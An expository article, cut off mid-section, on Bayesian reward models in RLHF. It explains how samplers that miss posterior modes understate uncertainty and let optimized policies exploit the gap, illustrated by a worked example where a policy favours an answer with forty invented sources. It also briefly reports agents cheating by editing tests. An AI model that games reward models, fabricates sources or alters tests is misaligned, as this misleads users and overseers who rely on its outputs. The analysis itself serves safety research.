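# Missed modes in reward posteriors: how they make uncertainty too narrow and let policies exploit it

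## Reward posteriors, their modes, and what the uncertainty is used for

A reward model is a function, now usually a neural network, that scores an AI system's output by estimating how good people would find it. Developers fit the reward model to human judgments, then train the system itself, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model learns from a limited number of judgments, it misjudges some outputs, and a policy that optimizes hard against it tends to produce those outputs. This problem is known as reward hacking.

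One response is to use a Bayesian reward model, which replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. The spread of this distribution indicates how far to trust each score, but only if the computed posterior resembles the true one. For neural networks, the true posterior usually has many separate peaks, or modes, and the usual software may find only one of them.

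### From comparisons to a posterior

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to put a number on either, so the data are comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into choice probabilities. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study comparing ways to measure reward-model uncertainty, gives it in this form for a prompt x and two answers y and y′:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

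Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Some versions multiply the rewards by a constant β. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses β to model how reliably an annotator picks the better option. An annotator with a high β picks the better option nearly always, and one with a β near zero chooses almost at random.

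Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons carry no information about the overall level. (One of the training losses in *RewardUQ* has an extra term to pin the level down. It pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero.)

Write θ for the network's parameters and D for the set of comparisons. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the product, over all comparisons, of the probability that a network with parameters θ gives to the answer people actually chose. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes this product as large as possible, since the standard loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over the comparisons. A Bayesian also needs a prior, p(θ), which expresses how plausible each setting was before any comparison came in. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero,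 with density proportional to exp(−‖θ‖² / 2τ²), which favours small weights. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior over parameters, and since each θ defines a reward function, it is also the reward posterior. The denominator is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that, under the Gaussian prior, the negative logarithm of the posterior is the training loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. So a network trained in the ordinary way with such a penalty sits at or near a peak of the posterior. The Bayesian method also keeps the rest of the distribution.

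To predict a reward, one draws many settings of θ from the posterior and scores the same answer with each resulting network. The mean of the scores is the predicted reward, and their variance (or its square root) is the reported uncertainty. As the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains, the uncertainty is low when the sampled networks agree and high when they disagree.

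This spread measures only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. It does not measure aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the labels, which remains however much data is collected because people disagree. Suppose that 60% of people prefer y to y′. In a sample of ten comparisons, the share preferring y could easily be anything from 40% to 80%, so the gap between the two rewards is unclear. Ten thousand comparisons fix the share to within about half a percentage point and the gap at close to 0.41. The epistemic uncertainty is then almost gone, but the next label is as hard to predict as before. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a Bradley-Terry model that represents the two kinds of uncertainty separately, with a random variable for the noise behind each preference and a distribution over the weights of the network's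 last layer for epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters because a penalty that mixed the two would lower the scores of answers merely because people disagree about them.

### Modes and basins

One can picture the posterior as a landscape over parameter space in which height stands for probability. A mode is a local peak: a setting of the parameters that fits better than its surroundings. A basin is the region around a mode, cut off from other modes by parameters that fit badly. (The word makes more sense with the landscape upside down, with the training loss as height and good fits at the bottom of valleys.)

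Many of the modes in a neural network's posterior are copies of each other. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Flipping the sign of every weight and bias attached to a neuron also leaves it unchanged if the activation function is tanh. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) describes how such symmetries fill the posterior with equally likely modes. In *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026) fitted a network with two hidden neurons and seven parameters, and its posterior had eight modes. This matches the number expected from the symmetries, which is two orders of the neurons times four combinations of signs. Ten hidden neurons would give about 3.7 billion.

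Missing these copies is harmless because they all assign the same rewards. The modes to worry about are functionally distinct, meaning that they assign different rewards to some outputs. The set of outputs on which they clearly differ is their disagreement region. An experiment in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) separated the two kinds by mapping all the symmetric copies in a small network's posterior onto one another, which left three functionally distinct modes.

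A reward posterior can have several modes because the data do not determine which reward is correct. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of an agent that keeps returning to a state from which its preferred action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward on any one of the three explains this behaviour. An observer who settles on one explanation will predict the agent's choices correctly until someone blocks the way to one of the states.

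It is less clear how separate the modes are for a large network. Kobialka and colleagues try to explain why posteriors look less and less fragmented as networks gain more neurons than the task requires. Part of their explanation uses a linear network with a single hidden neuron, whose output is the input times w₁w₂. When the data require w₁w₂ = 1, the solutions form two disconnected sets, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Adding a second neuron connects these sets, because it can keep the network's output constant while the first neuron's weights pass through zero and change sign. This path connects copies of the same function, which does not imply that networks with different rewards are also connected.

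### Sampling chains, mixing and R-hat

Nobody can write down a neural network's posterior in a usable form, because the constant p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing p(D) by comparing only two settings at a time, so that the constant cancels. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic scheme. The sampler starts at one setting, proposes a random jump to another, and accepts or rejects it. In the simplest version, it always accepts a setting with a higher posterior than the current one. If the posterior is lower, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the current one, and otherwise stays where it is. The sequence of settings is a Markov chain because each setting depends only on the one before. Large jumps are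 mostly rejected because they land on settings that fit the data poorly, while small jumps produce nearly identical samples.

Over an infinitely long run, such a chain spends time in every region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Mixing is the chain's movement through the whole posterior in those proportions, and the practical question is how long it takes. Suppose that a network at the mode predicts thirty of the comparisons almost with certainty, and that the networks between this basin and the next treat the same thirty as coin flips, all else being equal. The likelihood in between is then lower by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The chain would accept a step there about once in a billion attempts. (Cleverer samplers do better, but the same valley is in their way.)

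Papamarkou and colleagues had trouble getting chains to converge on a network with fewer than a hundred parameters. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) trained a network four times from different random starts, reached four different modes, and started one chain at each. On a small network, the chains agreed for nearly every sampler. On a medium-sized network, the chains of one type of sampler seemed stuck near their starting points. The chains of another type agreed on the noise level and the test error, but moved so slowly that their output was equivalent to only 70 to 170 independent draws.

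The standard check for this kind of trouble is R-hat, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the current version. Take M chains with N draws each, and follow a single number, say the predicted reward of one particular answer. Let W be the average of the variances inside the individual chains, and let B be N times the variance of the M chain means. Then

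R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)/N · W + B/N ] / W )

The expression in square brackets estimates the posterior variance from all the chains together. If the chains are sampling the same distribution, it is about equal to W and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose instead that one chain of 1,000 draws stays around a reward of 2 and another of the same length stays around −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then W is 0.25, B is 4,500, and R-hat is about 4.4, although each chain looks stable by itself. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains from widely scattered starting points and using a threshold of 1.01, much stricter than the older 1.1. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that a chain that is still drifting raises R-hat too.

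If both chains in the example had stayed around 2, R-hat would have been close to 1 whether or not a solution near −1 existed, because R-hat can only detect disagreement between regions that some chain has visited. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026), in *The MCMC convergence graph*, warn that chains can each look well mixed while together missing modes or giving them the wrong weight. They define a mode by the sampler's behaviour, as a region that a chain does not leave within any feasible run, even if it contains several local peaks (roughly a basin, in the vocabulary above).

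Papamarkou and colleagues found that chains that had not converged still gave highly accurate predictions in their classification examples. On data like the training data, modes that fit equally well will mostly agree, so a sampler loses little accuracy there by missing some. But a policy under optimization moves away from such data, so this finding doesn't show that missed modes are harmless in a reward posterior.

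### From inverse reinforcement learning to neural reward models

Sampling reward functions with a Markov chain goes back to Ramachandran and Amir, who used it for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an expert's goals from the expert's actions. They assumed that the expert picks an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value, put a prior on the rewards, and sampled the posterior with an algorithm they named PolicyWalk. They called this posterior "typically multimodal", but their proof of rapid mixing covers only a uniform prior with tightly bounded rewards, which limits how far the probability can drop between modes. Their method also had to find the optimal policy for the rewards it was testing, which confined it to small, solvable environments, as Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.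 Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoided this step by using comparisons and the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which requires no planning. They sampled only the last-layer weights of a neural network and froze the rest. A laptop could then produce 100,000 reward functions for an Atari game in about five minutes, while the older approach needed more than ten hours to produce one.

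When the features are frozen and the reward is linear in them, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave in the last-layer weights. The log of a Gaussian prior is concave too, so the posterior over those weights has only one mode, which the sampler will probably find. But this posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves, which came from one training run. Another run might have produced different features that fit the comparisons just as well. Zhou and Biyik likewise use a single Gaussian, in a low-dimensional slice of parameter space that passes through one trained network. Methods like these are fast, but by construction they describe only one mode.

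### What the uncertainty is used for

Developers use the reported uncertainty in three places. The first is policy optimization, where they can lower the reward of any output to which the sampled reward functions give widely different rewards. They typically subtract a multiple of the reported uncertainty from the mean, which gives the penalized reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives several such rules from one formula, and notes that the lowered reward is "only as informative as the posterior" behind it. A blunter option is to drop uncertain outputs from training.

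The uncertainty also helps decide which comparisons to ask people about. Human labels are expensive and each supplies at most one bit of information, so it is useful to choose the most informative questions. Zhou and Biyik draw reward functions from the posterior and pick the pair of options with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. If all the sampled functions predict the same winner with the same confidence, the pair has zero information gain and they don't ask about it.

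Finally, a high spread can flag unfamiliar outputs. Jospin and colleagues list as an advantage of Bayesian networks that they should assign high epistemic uncertainty to inputs unlike the training data instead of making a confident wrong prediction. Hahami and colleagues mention 2026 work by Xu and others that sends cases where a reward model's uncertainty is high to a stronger language model for judgment. Brown and Niekum suggest that performance bounds computed from posterior samples may help detect reward hacking.

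A sampler that stays in one mode of the reward posterior, and misses others that fit the comparisons equally well, underestimates uncertainty on the outputs where the modes disagree. The uncertainty penalty on those outputs is then too small, a comparison that would distinguish the modes looks uninformative, and uncertainty checks don't flag the policy when it starts producing those outputs.

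## How a missed mode leads a cautious policy to a bad action: a worked example

Suppose people compared answers from a research assistant and usually preferred the answer with more sources. Every source in the answers was genuine, so two reward functions explain the comparisons equally well. The first credits any source, while the second credits genuine sources and heavily penalizes invented ones. The reward posterior may have a mode for each, which we call mode 1 and mode 2 respectively.

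The assistant can now give one of two answers. The familiar response cites a few genuine sources, like the answers in the comparisons. The unusual response cites forty sources, all invented. The two modes assign these rewards, with the standard deviation inside each mode after the ± sign:

| | Posterior weight | Familiar response | Unusual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 0.8 | 1 ± 0.1 | 3 ± 0.2 |
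| Mode 2 | 0.2 | 1 ± 0.1 | −5 ± 0.2 |

A mode's weight is the share of the posterior probability in its basin. Two modes can fit equally well but have different weights, for instance because one basin is wider.

The numbers are made up, but the literature has similar cases. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes two theories about a variable that is meant to indicate harm. Under one theory it equals 1 when harm has occurred, and under the other when someone has recorded harm. The theories' predictions differ only when somebody tampers with the records, so no observation favours either theory while the records are accurate. Hahami and colleagues illustrate their penalty rules with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high reward while two flag it, the same split as here. Such splits don't always appear. In the overparameterized networks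 of *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025), the distribution of predictions sometimes had several peaks and sometimes one, depending on the sizes of the network and the training set.

### Within-mode and between-mode variance

The law of total variance gives the uncertainty that the full posterior should report. It states that the variance of a quantity equals the average variance inside groups plus the variance of the group means. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, apply it to Bayesian predictions. Here the groups are the modes. Let w be the weight of mode 1, μ₁ and μ₂ the mean rewards under the two modes, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations inside them. Then

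Var(r) = w·s₁² + (1 − w)·s₂² + w(1 − w)·(μ₁ − μ₂)²

The first two terms are the within-mode variance and the last is the between-mode variance. To derive the last term, start from the overall mean, wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂. Mode 1 lies (1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂) above this mean, and mode 2 lies w(μ₁ − μ₂) below it. Squaring the two distances and weighting them by w and 1 − w gives

[ w(1 − w)² + (1 − w)w² ]·(μ₁ − μ₂)²

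and the bracket simplifies to w(1 − w).

For the unusual response, the overall mean is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4. The within-mode variance is 0.04 and the between-mode variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 8² = 10.24, so the total variance is 10.28 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. More than 99% of the variance comes from the difference between the two modes' means. A sampler that never leaves mode 1 gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about a sixteenth of the correct value. For the familiar response, the between-mode variance is zero, so the same sampler gets both the mean and the standard deviation right.

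Statisticians have long warned about leaving out the second kind of variance. Dustin and Clarke cite David Draper's 1995 argument that authors mainly consider the within-model part. *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) says that ignoring the alternatives to a chosen model leads to overconfident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than people think. That warning was about analysts who pick one statistical model and discard the rest. A chain stuck in one basin does the same by accident, and so does a method that treats the checkpoints of a single training run as posterior samples. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that such checkpoints mainly capture the variance inside one basin, and that capturing the variance between modes takes separately trained networks.

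More data of the same kind makes the stuck sampler's uncertainty estimate worse. Variance within each mode is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so four times as many would halve the standard deviation inside each mode, to 0.1 for the unusual response. If none of the new answers contains invented sources, the weights of the modes and the gap between them stay the same. The correct standard deviation is therefore still 3.2, and the reported one is now too small by a factor of 32.

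In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) trained networks on part of a wavy curve and tested them on inputs outside that part. Wide networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make long jumps, gave intervals so narrow that they almost never contained the true curve. Sheinkman and Wade suggest poor mixing, which can make a sampler miss modes, as a possible cause of such overconfidence. But variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior and tends to settle around one mode, generally gave better uncertainty estimates. Missed modes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and it is hard to say how much of the error comes from them.

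### Scoring the two responses

Suppose that the developers subtract one standard deviation from the mean reward. (Other rules subtract a multiple of the variance or take the lowest sampled reward.) The scores are then:

| | Familiar response | Unusual response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in mode 1, no penalty | 1 | 3 | unusual |
| Stuck in mode 1, with penalty | 0.9 | 2.8 | unusual |
| Full posterior, no penalty | 1 | 1.4 | unusual |
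| Full posterior, with penalty | 0.9 | −1.8 | familiar |

With the stuck sampler, the penalty hardly changes anything unless it is very large. If k is the number of standard deviations subtracted, the familiar response scores higher when 1 − 0.1k exceeds 3 − 0.2k, which requires k to be above 20. With the full posterior, any k above about 0.13 is enough.

A coefficient of 20 is far outside the usual range. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) puts reward and uncertainty on a common scale and varies the weight on uncertainty from 0 (reward only) to 1 (uncertainty only). Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was highest at 0.8, which corresponds to a coefficient of 4 if the two weights add up to one. The comparison is rough because the paper's uncertainty measure isn't a posterior standard deviation.

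Raising the coefficient also has a more basic problem. Suppose another unusual response cites forty genuine sources and gets a reward of 3 ± 0.2 from both modes. The stuck sampler gives this response the same reward and uncertainty as the one with invented sources, so any coefficient that rejects the bad response also rejects the good one. With the full posterior, the good response gets a penalized reward of 2.8 and the policy accepts it.

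Perhaps surprisingly, the mean reward under the full posterior, in the third row of the table, still favours the invented sources by 1.4 to 1, even though this posterior includes mode 2. If the reward measured everything people care about, choosing the unusual response would be the right decision on average. But the Bradley-Terry scale measures how consistently people prefer one answer to another. A gap of 6 between the responses, as in mode 2, means that people would choose the familiar one 99.8% of the time. The gap could be the same whether the other answer is a nuisance or a disaster, which is a reason to be cautious about a one-in-five chance that mode 2 is correct.

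*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends estimating the overall probability of harm, instead of arbitrarily settling on one explanation, when several fit the data equally well but only one predicts harm. It also recommends rejecting an action if some sufficiently plausible interpretation makes it dangerous. In the example, the probability of a strongly negative reward is 20% under the full posterior. The stuck sampler's estimate is practically zero, because even a reward of 0 is fifteen standard deviations below its mean. A threshold on the probability of harm would not help if the sampler never visits the explanation that predicts harm.

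The policy's choice depends much less on the exact weight of mode 2 than on whether the posterior estimate includes that mode at all. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, point out that the weights are hard to compute even when every mode is known, because that requires integrating the posterior over each basin. But with a penalty of one standard deviation, the policy rejects the unusual response whenever the estimated weight of mode 2 is above about 0.05, so an estimate of 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.2 would lead to the same choice. Without the penalty, the policy would reject the response only if the weight were above 0.25.

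### Why optimization finds such responses

The policy in this example had only two responses to choose from, but a real policy can produce an enormous number. Few of them may lie in the disagreement region, but optimization favors high-scoring responses, and the sampled mode gives high scores to the responses it overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts supervised learning, where a prediction error often has no further effect, with policy optimization, which steers the policy toward places where the model is wrong.

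The simplest form of optimization is best-of-n sampling: draw n candidates from the policy, score them all, and return the one with the highest score. Suppose that a fraction p of the candidates lies in the disagreement region. The chance that all n candidates fall outside it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one candidate in the region) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Let p be 1%, and let every candidate resemble either the familiar or the unusual response. With the stuck sampler, an unusual candidate beats every familiar one by 2.8 to 0.9, so the system returns an unusual response whenever it has drawn one. The last two columns show the average reward of the returned response according to the stuck sampler, and its average reward if mode 2 is correct:

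| Candidates | Chance of an unusual response | Reported mean reward | Actual reward if mode 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.30 | 0.11 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.85 | −4.54 |

The reported reward nearly triples while the actual reward collapses. If the error is rarer, the same thing happens, but it typically takes more draws. If one candidate in a thousand is unusual, 256 draws still include at least one 23% of the time, and about 700 draws do half the time.

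*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value most. In many cases, the results get better before they get worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) computes an example with five possible outputs, where the output with the highest score is a bad one that the policy produces 0.5% of the time. As n grows, the average true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, because the scores are correct for the more common outputs, and then falls towards 0.10. Yu and colleagues measured a milder version with a real reward model. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. These cases show what optimization does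 to errors in a score, but they don't show that missed modes caused the errors.

Reinforcement learning also increases the share of overrated responses, by changing the policy's probabilities. The policy is usually penalized for drifting from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues give the ideal result: the new policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/c), where r is the reward and c is the strength of the drift penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. With the stuck sampler's penalized rewards, the share of unusual responses rises from 1% to 31% at c = 0.5 and to 99% at c = 0.2. With the full posterior's penalized rewards, the share falls to about one in 22,000 at c = 0.5.

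Drawing more samples from the stuck chain doesn't help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of each evaluator in a group into a part that all of them share, c, and an independent part of its own, u. For J evaluators,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

while the expected disagreement among the evaluators depends only on Var(u). Draws from one basin behave like such a group. If mode 2 is correct, they all overrate the unusual response by about 8 and differ from each other by about 0.2. A million draws average out the small differences and leave the 8 untouched. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be identified from the evaluators' scores alone, without outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

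### What a calibration test would show

Developers could easily miss this problem when they test the reward model. Suppose again that mode 2 is correct, and that they test mode 1 on 1,000 random pairs of responses from the unoptimized policy. About 20 pairs contain one familiar and one unusual response. In each of these, mode 1 gives the unusual response an 88% chance of winning, but that response almost always loses. Averaged over all 1,000 pairs, this adds less than two percentage points to the calibration error, a small enough increase to be hidden by noisy labels.

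The usual test is even weaker because it uses comparisons held out from the same collection as the training data. Both modes remain in the posterior only if that collection contains almost no comparisons between familiar and unusual responses, so the held-out set probably contains almost none either. Wahi makes the general point that a class of mistakes too rare to dominate a calibration metric can still dominate the optimized policy.

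In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) assigned refugees to cities in a simulation designed so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Standard methods still reported employment gains of around 60%. The paper's theoretical examples show that large false gains can occur even when the model is accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated, and a second model trained on separate data evaluates the policy. The second model removes the effect of random noise, but not a bias that both models share. Two reward models that end up in the same basin would likewise share their errors.

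### When a missed mode does harm

A missed mode leads to a bad action when the modes disagree about some outputs, the policy can reach those outputs, and the sampled mode overrates them. If any of these conditions fails, the stuck sampler causes either no damage or a different kind of damage.

Modes that differ only in how the neurons are labeled predict the same rewards. The between-mode variance is therefore zero, and the sampler stuck in one mode gives the same numbers as the full posterior.

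Whether the policy can reach the disagreement region depends on how hard it searches. If one candidate in a million is unusual, 256 draws will include one about 0.03% of the time. Wahi notes that parameter updates can make a very unlikely behaviour common, so the effect of training is harder to bound. Selection doesn't always uncover exploits. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to select among AI agents' possible next actions, then checked 2,300 successful attempts for cheating, such as editing the tests, and found 17 cases. Cheating was no more common with selection than without it.

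Now suppose that the sampler is stuck in mode 2. It reports −5 ± 0.2 for the unusual response, which is as overconfident as before, and the penalized reward is −5.2. The policy picks the familiar response, as it would with the full posterior and a penalty. The sampler has missed 80% of the posterior, and the only cost is a lost opportunity: if mode 1 is correct, the policy gives up a response worth 3 for one worth 1. Being stuck in mode 1 is harmless too if mode 1 happens to be correct. More candidates then make the answers steadily better, which is one of the four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues derive for best-of-n. (The others are a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline.)

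We shouldn't count on being stuck in the harmless mode, since a large model may have many separate disagreement regions. Suppose ten are within the policy's reach, and the sampled mode is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one, independently of the others. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The policy will ignore the regions that the sampled mode underrates and move towards one that it overrates.

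## Deciding whether the missed modes would change the reward

A neural network's posterior has so many modes that every practical sampler misses nearly all of them. Most are copies of one another and can be ignored. It is harder to tell whether any of the others would give different rewards to outputs that the policy can produce. Most of the detailed evidence comes from classifiers, not reward models, and it is mixed.

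### Copies of the same function

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write this in matrix form. If W₁ and W₂ hold the weights into and out of the layer, η is the activation function and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

W₂Pᵀ · η(P W₁x) = W₂PᵀP · η(W₁x) = W₂ · η(W₁x)

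The first step works because η acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The second works because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. The N neurons in a layer can be ordered in N! ways.

Sign flips create even more copies of each mode. For tanh, the sign changes before and after the neuron cancel because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For a sigmoid, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the flip also works if the next layer's bias absorbs the extra constant. Each of the N neurons can be flipped or not, which gives 2^N combinations. With the N! orderings of the neurons, every mode has 2^N · N! equivalent settings. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) gives this count for a single layer. For fifty neurons, it is about 3 × 10⁷⁹.

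Missing these copies does no harm, even when the sampler has to weigh functionally distinct modes against each other. The usual priors treat all neurons alike, so the copies of a mode are equally probable, and every functionally distinct mode has the same number of copies (apart from special cases, such as a network with two identical neurons). Leaving out the extra copies therefore doesn't change the modes' relative weights, so the sampler only needs to visit one copy of each mode, in the right proportions.

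### What remains after removing the copies

Yallup and colleagues looked for functionally distinct modes in a problem small enough to explore thoroughly. The task was a noisy version of XOR in which the network should output 1 if two input numbers have the same sign and 0 if their signs differ. The training data were 220 points scattered around four corners, with 10 to 100 points per corner and enough noise for the groups to overlap. The network had two hidden neurons and nine parameters.

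Nested sampling starts with points spread over the whole prior and repeatedly replaces the worst-fitting point with a better one. The points close in on several peaks at once, so no chain has to cross the valleys between them. The method also estimates each mode's weight. The computation it needs limits it to roughly a thousand parameters, far fewer than a modern reward model has.

The sampler found 14 prominent modes, counting only those with at least a thousandth of the weight of the largest. When Yallup and colleagues restricted the prior to exclude equivalent settings, 2 modes remained and the combined predictions did not appear to change. The original count of 14 roughly fits the formula above, which gives eight copies of each solution for two neurons, or 16 for two solutions.

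The two remaining modes made different predictions. The one with the higher peak fit the training data better, but on new data from the same four corners it did worse than the full posterior, while the other mode did better than the full posterior. Selecting only for the best fit would therefore have chosen the mode that generalized worse. This is one small dataset, and different noise might have favored the other mode, but it shows that modes can still disagree after the copies are removed, even with nine parameters.

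Yallup and colleagues expect larger networks to have more competing solutions, but they didn't test this. Kobialka and colleagues argue that extra neurons can join separate solutions together, which suggests that larger networks would have fewer.

### Text classifiers that follow different rules

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so it matters whether separate fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint end up in different basins. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), using 100 classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint of BERT, a 2018 language model. Each classifier judges whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer. The researchers did not test reward models or optimize a policy against the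 classifiers.

To find out whether two networks share a basin, one can mix their parameters in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. This is linear interpolation. With θ₁ and θ₂ as the two parameter settings,

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, for α between 0 and 1

If the loss L rises along the way, there is a barrier. Its height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

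BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [ αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂) ] }

For example, if the two networks have losses of 0.4 and 0.6 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier there is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Barrier height can overlook a ridge in the middle of the path. Suppose that the loss starts at 0.6, falls to 0.2, rises to 0.5, falls to 0.2 again and ends at 0.6. It never exceeds the line between the ends, so the barrier height is zero, although a ridge of 0.3 separates the two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any stretch of the path:

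CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of BH( θ(γ), θ(β) )

They calculated this gap for every pair of classifiers, using ordinary sentence pairs, and grouped the classifiers with small gaps between them. This produced two clusters, the smaller with 12 classifiers. They then tested the classifiers on diagnostic sentence pairs that use the same words but don't imply each other, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". A classifier that only checks for shared words gets these pairs wrong.

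| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Pairs with misleading word overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The clusters differ by half a percentage point on ordinary data and by a factor of three on the diagnostic set. Even the larger cluster got most of the misleading pairs wrong, but it relied less on shared words. On another diagnostic set, where grammatical structure is misleading, the networks that did well tended to belong to the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster uses sentence structure while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. They also tried matching neurons across networks and found no reordering that explained the separation.

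Longer training is unlikely to remove the split. In a second task, recognizing questions that mean the same thing, networks near the boundary sometimes drifted to the larger cluster, but those in the middle of either cluster settled more firmly into it.

The results for other tasks and models are weaker. In the second task, the clusters' scores on the diagnostic set differed only slightly, at 43.6 and 42.4. In a third, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 networks stood apart, and it did better than the others on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its networks were of similar size. BERT's clusters also largely disappeared when the final layer was trained first and the rest afterwards. Whether fine-tuning leads to several basins thus depends on the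 checkpoint and the training recipe, so a result for BERT may not hold for a current reward model.

Juneja and colleagues also connected the two clusters by a curved path along which the loss on ordinary data stayed nearly constant, so the clusters may belong to one connected region. But the networks on this path did not all behave alike on the diagnostic set. Some had a higher loss on the misleading pairs than the networks at either end.

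### Whether separately trained transformers are connected

According to one conjecture, separately trained networks would all lie in a single basin if their neurons were put in the same order. If this held for reward models, the valleys between modes would largely result from differences in neuron order.

Reordering neurons doesn't fully remove the barrier between transformers, the networks behind current language models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe other changes that preserve a transformer's function in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. For example, one can rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer if the surrounding weights compensate. The barrier between two small GPT-2-style models they trained from scratch was 4.35. Learning the best reordering reduced it to 1.58, and allowing rotations reduced it to 0.41. For small image-recognition transformers,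 the same method removed the barrier entirely.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to much larger language models by transforming both networks instead of only one. They measured these barriers on Wikipedia text:

| Pair of models | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 |
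| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The results show that much of the apparent separation comes from symmetries. Li and Shen also take them as a sign that networks converge to functionally similar solutions, but the evidence for that is weaker, for three reasons.

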